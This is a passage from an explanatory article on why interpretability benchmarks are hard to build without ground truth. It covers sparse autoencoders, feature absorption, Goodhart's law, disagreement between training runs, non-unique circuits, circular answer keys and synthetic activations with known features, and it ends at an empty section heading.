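# Benchmarking interpretability methods when the true structure of activations is unknown

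## Activations, features and what an interpretability benchmark measures

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Its methods produce a description of some structure inside a trained network, usually a language model like those behind chatbots. They might list the concepts that the network represents or map the components that perform a task. To find out which methods work, researchers need benchmarks, which are standard tests that give competing methods comparable scores. Most machine learning benchmarks rely on ground truth, an independent record of the correct answers. Nobody has such a record for the inside of a real language model, so researchers have had to look for substitutes.

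### Features as directions

A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google often used in interpretability research, the vector has 2,304 entries. Reading the entries one at a time is rarely informative, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

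Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network may represent internally, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. If an activation, pictured as an arrow, extends far along the furriness direction, the layer represents the input as strongly furry. To measure how far it extends, researchers scale the direction to length 1, multiply its entries by the matching entries of the activation, and add up the products.

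The general claim is the linear representation hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j} \rho_j(x)\, w_j .$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the strength of property $j$ in that input, and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. Only the final sum has to be linear. Computing $\rho_j(x)$, such as whether a text mentions a dog, may take many nonlinear steps. Part of the evidence for this linear structure comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds an engineering argument: layers consist mostly of linear operations, so a later layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

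*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. "Feature" also has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that people can understand. They provisionally settled on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. Some structure may be curved. Shi and colleagues point to one language model's curved representation of character counts, which a set of straight directions can only approximate piece by piece.

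An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlaps can be small in high dimensions because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

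Features with overlapping directions can interfere with each other, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one feature is active, with strength $t$, then measuring along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Replacing negative values with zero (ReLU) recovers the correct strengths exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, they cancel, the activation is zero, and no procedure can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues themselves considered it very unclear how far these toy results carry over to large networks.

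### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$. In its basic form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give it in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, the two steps are

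$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, a unit with a rule for when it fires (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and its bias) and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

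the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' values. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between an accurate reconstruction and a sparse one. Some later designs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest latents.

Take the activation $x = (3, 1, 2)$ and an SAE with four latents, whose directions are $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Let the encoder use the same four directions with a bias of $-0.2$ on each, and let the decoder have no bias. Measuring $x$ along the directions gives 3, 2.2, −0.4 and −1. After the bias and the ReLU, only two latents remain active, with values 2.8 and 2.0. The decoder then computes

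$$\hat{x} = 2.8\,(1, 0, 0) + 2.0\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.8,\ 1.2,\ 1.6).$$

The squared error is $0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.24$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.48, so the loss is 0.72. The first latent is 2.8 instead of 3 because of the bias. Training with the penalty tends to produce similar shrinkage, because smaller values reduce the penalty.

Two numbers usually accompany any trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input; in the example it is 2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

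$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2} .$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean activation. If the error of 0.24 were typical and activations lay at an average squared distance of 5 from their mean, explained variance would be $1 - 0.24/5 = 0.952$. Real SAEs are much larger. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activation, and aimed for an L0 between 80 and 320.

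Neither number measures whether the latents correspond to anything the network uses. An SAE can score well on explained variance by reproducing whatever varies most, and Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the network's behaviour beyond the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's behaviour used two.

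### Probes, steering and circuits

Besides SAEs, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations or latents to predict a labelled property, such as whether a text is in French. A good score shows that the information is present in the activation. A poor score is weaker evidence that it is absent, because most probes are linear and can miss information that a nonlinear decoder would recover. Shi and colleagues give an example with two independent features stored as opposite directions in a single dimension, each active with probability $p$. A decoder with a ReLU recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 95% when $p$ is 0.05, while the best linear decoder never recovers more than half.

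Steering means changing an activation while the network runs, by adding a direction to it or clamping a latent to a chosen value, and watching how the output changes. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes how, under the linear representation hypothesis, one direction can be used both to measure a concept (probing) and to intervene on behaviour (steering). A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with a particular behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence.

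### Scoring without labels

In image classification, people label the photographs in advance, so a label such as "tabby cat" does not depend on how the classifier works. The classifier's score is the share of photographs on which it agrees with the labels. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability lacks a forcing function found in mainstream machine learning, where a new method must show gains on established benchmarks.

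An SAE returns tens of thousands of directions, but Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody can check directly how well it has learned a language model's "true features", because those features are unknown. Researchers can read every weight and activation in an open model, but they have no record of its features, and a single correct record may not exist.

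Human annotators cannot supply the ground truth either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Annotators can judge whether an explanation sounds convincing, which is useful to know but does not establish that it matches the model's reasoning.

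### Structure, understanding and usefulness

An interpretability benchmark might score at least three things: whether a method finds the network's real structure, whether people can understand its output, and whether that output is useful for something. Doing well on one is weak evidence of doing well on the others.

Accuracy about structure, which much of the literature calls faithfulness, is the hardest to score. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim about a feature, from weakest to strongest. The first is that an activation carries some information about the feature, and the second is that a given kind of decoder can read the feature's value accurately. The third is that the method has recovered the feature's direction. The last three concern function. The fourth is that the network behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation, the fifth is that intervening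 on the feature changes behaviour through the supposed pathway, and the sixth is that the explanation predicts the results of interventions it was never fitted to. Even a highly accurate probe supports only the lowest levels.

Understanding is easier to measure because people can be tested directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest showing people an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) turns this into a score, the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. If volunteers predict 60% of outputs correctly unaided and 75% with the explanation, the score is 0.15. Usefulness can be scored the same way, using the probability that people fix an error instead of the probability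 that they predict the output. Both scores are appealing largely because they don't require any knowledge of the network's true structure.

An explanation can help users without accurately describing the model, so its usefulness is weak evidence about structure. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words behind a model's answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they catch more of the model's mistakes and perform better at their task, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model did. Conversely, a complete printout of the weights is perfectly accurate but doesn't help users, because nobody can read it.

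Orgad and colleagues nonetheless want evaluation to centre on usefulness. They argue that interpretability methods should be tested against ordinary alternatives such as rewording the prompt or further training, and that success in practice is evidence that a finding reflects real model behaviour rather than an artefact of the analysis. The highlighting example limits the second argument, because practical success supports a claim about structure only when the task would have failed if the claim were wrong.

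### Goodhart's law

Researchers can't directly measure the quality that matters most, so they use measurable stand-ins called proxy scores. L0, explained variance and the accuracy of a probe that reads a handful of latents are all proxy scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated the kind of model in question. As Chanin notes, SAE design advances through small comparisons, such as testing a new penalty or activation function, and researchers use proxy scores to justify each change.

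Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the law a simple mathematical form. The measure is $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between the two. $M$ and $G$ may correlate well across all candidates, but keeping only those with the highest $M$ selects for a large $\xi$ as well as a large $G$, and the correlation is weaker among the candidates that remain. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed with equal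 spread, an SAE variant whose $M$ is two points above average has an expected $G$ only one point above average.

How bad this gets depends on how often large discrepancies occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when $\xi$ is normally distributed, the correlation among top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, the correlation can turn negative, so that pushing the score higher makes the real result worse. They call it the weak form of the law when further optimisation is useless, and the strong form when it does harm. In heavy-tailed settings, even an overall correlation of 0.9 may not justify keeping fewer than roughly the top half of the candidates.

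Optimisation can also produce cases where the proxy is no longer meaningful, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal Goodhart. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an SAE with unlimited width, which could have a separate latent for every possible activation. Its L0 would be 1 and its reconstruction perfect, the best possible result on both measures, but it would reveal nothing about the network.

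Labelled benchmarks have these problems too, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting, where a model fits the peculiarities of its training data, as an instance of the same law. But a team that suspects its image classifier has fitted one test set too closely can take new photographs, label them and measure again. A team studying a language model's features can't collect new labels in this way because the true features are unknown, so $\xi$ can grow unnoticed while the score improves.

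## Why the true structure is unknown and how benchmarks become circular

Different lists of features can account for a network's activations equally well. Researchers can record as many activations as they like, but more data of the same kind do not show which list is correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

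### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose every input to a network mentions an animal, and some of the animals are dogs. The activation is the direction $a$ when the animal is not a dog and $a + d$ when it is, because a dog is also an animal. Dictionary A contains the directions $a$ and $d$, while dictionary B contains $a$ and $a + d$. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly.

| Input | Activation | Active in dictionary A | Active in dictionary B |
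|---|---|---|---|
| Another animal | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| Dog | $a + d$ | $a$ and $d$ | $a + d$ |

If a quarter of the inputs are dogs, A has an L0 of $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.25$, while B has an L0 of 1. Explained variance is 1 for both, so B ranks higher because it is sparser. The penalty in a basic SAE, which adds up the latents' values, gives the same ranking. If $a$ and $d$ are perpendicular and every dictionary direction has length 1, B's second latent must have a value of $\sqrt{2}$ on dogs. The average penalty term is then $0.75 + 0.25 \times 1.41 \approx 1.10$ for B and 1.25 for A.

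Suppose the network uses A. A later layer detects animals by measuring the activation along $a$, and gets the same value for dogs as for cats. But in dictionary B, the latent for $a$ does not activate on dogs. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it would see cats, horses and birds, label it "animal", and perhaps conclude that the network does not treat dogs as animals. Neither L0 nor explained variance would reveal the mistake.

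An input with $d$ but without $a$ would expose the problem. Latents cannot be negative, so B cannot build $d$ by subtracting $a$ from $a + d$. But no such input exists, because every dog is an animal.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this pattern in trained SAEs and named it feature absorption. They built artificial activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second feature fire only alongside the first, as "dog" does with "animal". The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of both features' directions, as in dictionary B. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

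"A is for Absorption" looks for absorption in language models using a concept that can be checked, the first letter of a word. In one SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe's direction for "starts with S" (1 would mean the same direction and 0 perpendicular). That is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

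Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction before setting it to zero. The model therefore uses "starts with S" for "short", and anyone who relied on the main S latent would miss this.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language model SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure depends on thresholds chosen by inspecting examples. The measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent takes its place.

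### When the answer is unique

Under some conditions, the activations do determine the features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, and that the feature directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable. They also assume, roughly, that every combination of $K$ features occurs in many different proportions across the inputs. They prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations with a lower maximum number of active features per input. Any dictionary with fewer directions must use at least $2K$ features on some input.

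This theorem does not apply to the animal example because the activations there lie along only two lines, $a$ and $a + d$. If the strengths of $a$ and $d$ varied independently, B would lose its advantage. An activation of $2a + d$ would need two latents in B as well, and B could not represent $a + 2d$ at all. So whether the theorem applies to a real network depends on how freely its features vary, which nobody can check without knowing the features.

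*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the solution is unique only for certain dictionaries, such as those whose directions overlap little, and that whether SAEs learn such dictionaries is poorly understood. It adds that the usual SAE encoder is probably too simple to find the solutions that the theory covers. Shi and colleagues review negative results, including one in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. They caution that these results apply to particular mathematical models and do not show that every trained dictionary must fail in the same way.

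### Different runs, different features

If SAEs found a network's one true set of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average similarity, once using encoder directions and once decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

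Only 30% of latents were shared in the largest case, an SAE with about 131,000 latents trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. People often quote this figure alone, but it is not typical of all SAEs. An SAE with about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than those that keep the $k$ largest latents. Earlier work on small SAEs of this older kind had found more than 90% agreement.

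Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents looked meaningful. One had the description "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted its firing well, yet the latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a full list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

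A later study makes the disagreement look less severe. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in another run. The mean was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents fire less often, but even removing four times as many of them, which roughly makes up for the difference, damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones.

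As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but their individual directions differed. Many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and the runs seem to differ in a similar way. This helps anyone who wants to know which regions of activation space matter, but it doesn't solve the problem for anyone who wants to treat each latent as a separate concept.

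Peng and colleagues found agreement between SAEs of different sizes. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. In three hierarchies, including geography, SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered features best at every level, and some broad features disappeared as the SAEs grew and then returned. This seems to conflict with the finding that wider SAEs have more absorption. But the two studies used different models and measures, and both results could occur if feature recovery falls and then rises as SAEs get wider.

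Standard benchmark scores do not detect most of this variation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one common design on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction and several other SAEBench scores were close to the reference's. But by the strict definition that Paulo and Belrose used, only 2% of latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. By a looser criterion, which requires only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree on a partner, 67% of latents matched even at 5 million tokens. Still, researchers cannot use a score to determine which dictionary is right if it hardly changes while most of the directions change substantially.

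*Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritise consistency between runs, and reports a mean correlation of 0.80 between dictionaries from separate runs when researchers choose the SAE design well. Consistency would make results easier to build on but wouldn't make them correct, because runs can agree on the wrong answer. In the animal example, every well-trained SAE would converge on dictionary B.

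### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem, which is clearest in very small networks because researchers can check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and combine the results.

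They first searched for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. For each one, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit, and most were incompatible with one another.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could implement their steps. They tested each candidate match causally, by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so intervening on the network, often considered the gold standard in interpretability, did not narrow the options to one.

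Larger networks had more valid explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and one result suggests that the problem may be less severe in networks trained on more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but it did not fall significantly further beyond four gates. They also suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for every component left out. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a related point about methods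 that locate a mechanism by measuring each component's effect on the output. Several components may each be enough to produce the behaviour, so a large effect does not prove that the mechanism is in that component.

Non-uniqueness is not always a defect. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be happy with any explanation that works. But a benchmark with one circuit as its answer key would mark thousands of equally well-supported explanations as wrong.

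### What one layer's activations leave out

An SAE usually trains on the activations of a single layer. But a direction matters to a network only if later layers use it, which depends on their weights. Two networks could produce identical activations at one layer and use them differently in later layers. An SAE trained on that layer would return the same dictionary for both, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

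For instance, a layer might represent red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. An SAE with four latents can use one for each combination, so that one latent is active per input (an L0 of 1), or one for each colour and each shape, so that two are active (an L0 of 2). Training for sparsity favours the combinations, even if later layers treat colour and shape as separate variables.

Activations can also contain structure that the network doesn't use. If the inputs are pairs of numbers that lie on a complicated curve, the activations will trace a curve too, and an SAE may use many latents to describe it, even if the network processes the two numbers separately. Conversely, the network can use structure that the activations alone don't reveal. Suppose ten neurons together approximate $x^2$ and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their values. That sum is obvious from the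 next layer's weights, but nothing in the activations distinguishes it from other directions in the ten-dimensional space.

This argument has limits. Sparsity does not always favour combinations, because if three features from each of two groups are active at once, a dictionary of combinations needs nine active latents and a dictionary of separate features needs only six. Interventions can also supply some of the missing information, since a direction that changes the output in the expected way is probably close to something the network uses. Such a direction can still be incorrect, though. The "short" latent affected the model's spelling, although "starts with S" was only one component of its direction.

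Another defence is that the exact division may not matter, because a researcher with latents for red squares and red circles can work out the effect of "red" by considering both, and may learn everything they wanted to know. But the same argument could be made for individual neurons, whose values describe the activation perfectly and can be combined into any direction, and SAEs are supposed to save researchers the work of combining them.

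Some newer methods train on several layers at once, or on how well the reconstruction preserves the network's output. This adds information about what the network uses, but it does not necessarily solve the problem. For example, if a layer only rotates its input, an irrelevant curve keeps its shape, and a method trained on both the layer's input and output will still find it.

### Test data that share the method's assumptions

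Benchmark designers therefore have to get the correct answers from a source other than the activations. Often that source is not independent of the method being tested, which makes the benchmark circular. The dependence can come from shared assumptions, familiar concepts, earlier findings or the language model that grades the answers.

Designers who create their own test data risk building in the same assumptions as the method they are testing. SynthSAEBench, for example, is a benchmark of synthetic activations with known features. If designers make such activations by adding up a few directions, they assume the linear representation hypothesis, which SAEs also depend on. A high score then shows that SAEs work if networks are organised this way, but it is not evidence that they are.

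The same circularity can distort comparisons between SAE designs. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each type of encoder suits a particular arrangement of concepts in activation space and may entirely miss concepts arranged differently. It concludes that probably no single design is best for all arrangements. The arrangement chosen for the test data therefore influences which design scores best, and the ranking may not carry over to a language model.

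Circularity does little harm when the method fails, because assumptions shared with the benchmark can make a method look better than it is but cannot explain its failure. Chanin and colleagues gave their SAE artificial features that were linear, sparse and perpendicular, which is about as favourable as conditions get, and a simple hierarchy among them was still enough to cause absorption.

### Concepts that researchers already knew

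Researchers value SAEs largely because they might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Yet many tests use concepts that people chose in advance. In SAEBench's sparse probing test, researchers check whether a probe can predict a labelled concept from one or a few latents. The absorption test also relies on a concept chosen in advance, the first letter of a word.

Such tests examine only a small part of the dictionary. If each of the 26 letters had its own latent in an SAE with 16,000 latents, the spelling test would cover fewer than 0.2% of them. The rest could be meaningless without affecting the score. A dictionary that correctly recovers the network's features could even score lower if those features don't match the human-written labels.

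This is a serious problem if researchers treat the score as a measure of discovery. It matters much less if they want to use the SAE to track a known concept, such as signs of deception, because then the test resembles the intended use. Known concepts are also useful for exposing failures. If the "starts with S" latent misses "short", researchers have little reason to trust a latent for a subtler concept that nobody can check.

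### Answers from earlier interpretability work

A third source of answers is published research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that explains what each component of a circuit does by proposing hypotheses and running experiments to test them. They scored its explanations against expert explanations of six published circuits, which consisted mostly of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The agent agreed with the experts fairly often, though not consistently, and a simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass did about as well.

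Haklay and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that the experts were not always right. One published analysis of Pythia-160M had described a head as a "previous-token" head, which should attend mainly to the token just before the current one. In 150 samples of general text, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The original label concerned one narrow task, so the head may behave more consistently on that task, but the agent's experiments did not show a consistent pattern either.

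Another circuit, in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, tracks which object is in which box. The published analysis labels 40 of its heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to find the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples and found that several did not fit the label. They checked whether each head attended most to the correct object, whether its output favoured a wrong object, and whether replacing its output made the correct answer more likely.

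When published circuits serve as the answer key, a method can lose points for being more accurate than the experts who identified them. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect method scores 90%, while one that reproduces the labels exactly, errors included, scores 100%. Published circuits are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods that are close to expert level. They are more useful for catching methods that fail badly, or for checking whether a new method can reproduce a finding that several independent experiments support.

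### Language models that write and grade explanations

In the same study, GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. One of the six tasks was a famous one in which a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When asked directly, Claude, the agent, could list the published circuit for this task from memory, including individual heads and their roles. GPT-5, though made by a different company, also showed signs of remembering it. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original terminology, so this shared knowledge would have been easy to miss.

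To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into its experimental results. Accuracy hardly changed at first, but fell substantially once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture. The fall shows that the agent could not maintain its accuracy from memory alone. The stability at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because the agent might have remembered the answer or might still have seen the pattern in the data.

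This kind of circularity is harmful if the judge only decides whether an explanation sounds right, because two models with similar training may find the same wrong explanation plausible. Automated explanation scores for SAE latents are safer because they depend on recorded activations. A language model writes a description of a latent, a second model uses it to predict where the latent fires, and the score measures how well those predictions match the activations. If both models misunderstand the latent, the score should fall, provided that the test items do not give away the answer.

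Even then, the score measures the quality of the description, not whether the latent is a feature of the network. Some latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one SAE had excellent scores, and Gerasimov and colleagues note that even SAEs trained on random networks can yield plausible explanations.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't need expert labels or a language model as judge. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's predictions. The score uses the size of that change as the distance between the heads, and measures whether heads are closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The experts' groupings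 therefore reflect something real about how the networks work, although the groups are far from cleanly separated. Researchers can use the score to show that certain heads belong together, but not to check whether a written description of their job is correct.

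## Synthetic activations built from known features

One way to get activations with a known structure is to choose the features first and calculate the activations from them, without using a neural network. Researchers invent a list of directions, mix them at random into millions of artificial activations, and train an SAE on the results as if they came from a language model. Then they compare the SAE's latents with the original directions.

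### Generating the activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe a procedure that most synthetic tests of SAEs follow in some form:

1. Draw a direction $d_i$ for each feature by filling a vector with random numbers and scaling it to length 1. There are more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap.
2. Decide which features fire. In the simplest version, feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$, whatever the other features do.
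3. Draw a strength $c_i$ for each feature that fires, for example from a normal distribution with negative values replaced by zero. The other features get a strength of zero.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results, sometimes with a constant offset $b$:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i + b .$$

The directions stay fixed, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for every new activation.

Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. If features 1 and 3 fire with strengths 2 and 1 and there is no offset, the activation is $2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8)$. The SAE receives only those two numbers, while the researchers record which features produced them.

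Features in a language model probably don't fire independently, so some generators make synthetic features depend on one another. To make related features fire together, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a normally distributed number for each feature, with correlated numbers for related features, and make a feature fire when its number passes a threshold. For a feature that should fire on 10% of inputs, the threshold is 1.28, which a standard normal number exceeds 10% of the time. To create a hierarchy, they set a child feature's strength to zero whenever its parent is inactive, so "dog" never appears without "animal". They can also make siblings such as "dog" and "bird" mutually exclusive.

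### Measuring recovery

The simplest measure takes each true feature and finds the latent whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with it. Researchers then report the average of these best matches, or the share above a cutoff such as 0.8. Suppose an SAE trained on the three features above learns three latents, two of them identical. The cosine similarities are:

| | Latent 1: (1, 0) | Latent 2: (0.28, 0.96) | Latent 3: (1, 0) |
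|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1: (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Feature 2: (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Feature 3: (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The best matches are 1.00, 0.96 and 0.94, so all three features pass a cutoff of 0.8. But latent 2 is the best match for both feature 2 and feature 3, and latent 3 adds nothing.

A stricter measure pairs features and latents one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. Here the best pairing matches each feature to the latent with the same number, and the mean similarity is $(1.00 + 0.96 + 0.60)/3 \approx 0.85$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this mean the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They also report uniqueness, which is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. In the example it is 2/3, because latents 1 and 3 both match feature 1 best.

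These measures compare directions. A latent could have the right direction and still fire on the wrong inputs, so the third measure, F1, compares firing. It combines precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was really active) with recall (the share of the feature's firings that the latent caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

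If a feature fires on 10 of 1,000 inputs and its latent fires on 12, including 8 of those 10, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. Accuracy is 99.4%, but a latent that never fired would score 99.0%, so accuracy is not very informative for rare features.

With a known list of features, researchers can also test ideas that they couldn't settle on a real model, such as whether directions found by several SAEs are more likely to be real. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training two SAEs on activations generated from 512 features in 256 dimensions. The more closely a latent matched one in the other SAE, the more closely it tended to match a true feature, with a correlation of 0.63. But a small cluster of latents matched across the two SAEs and resembled no true feature.

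### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

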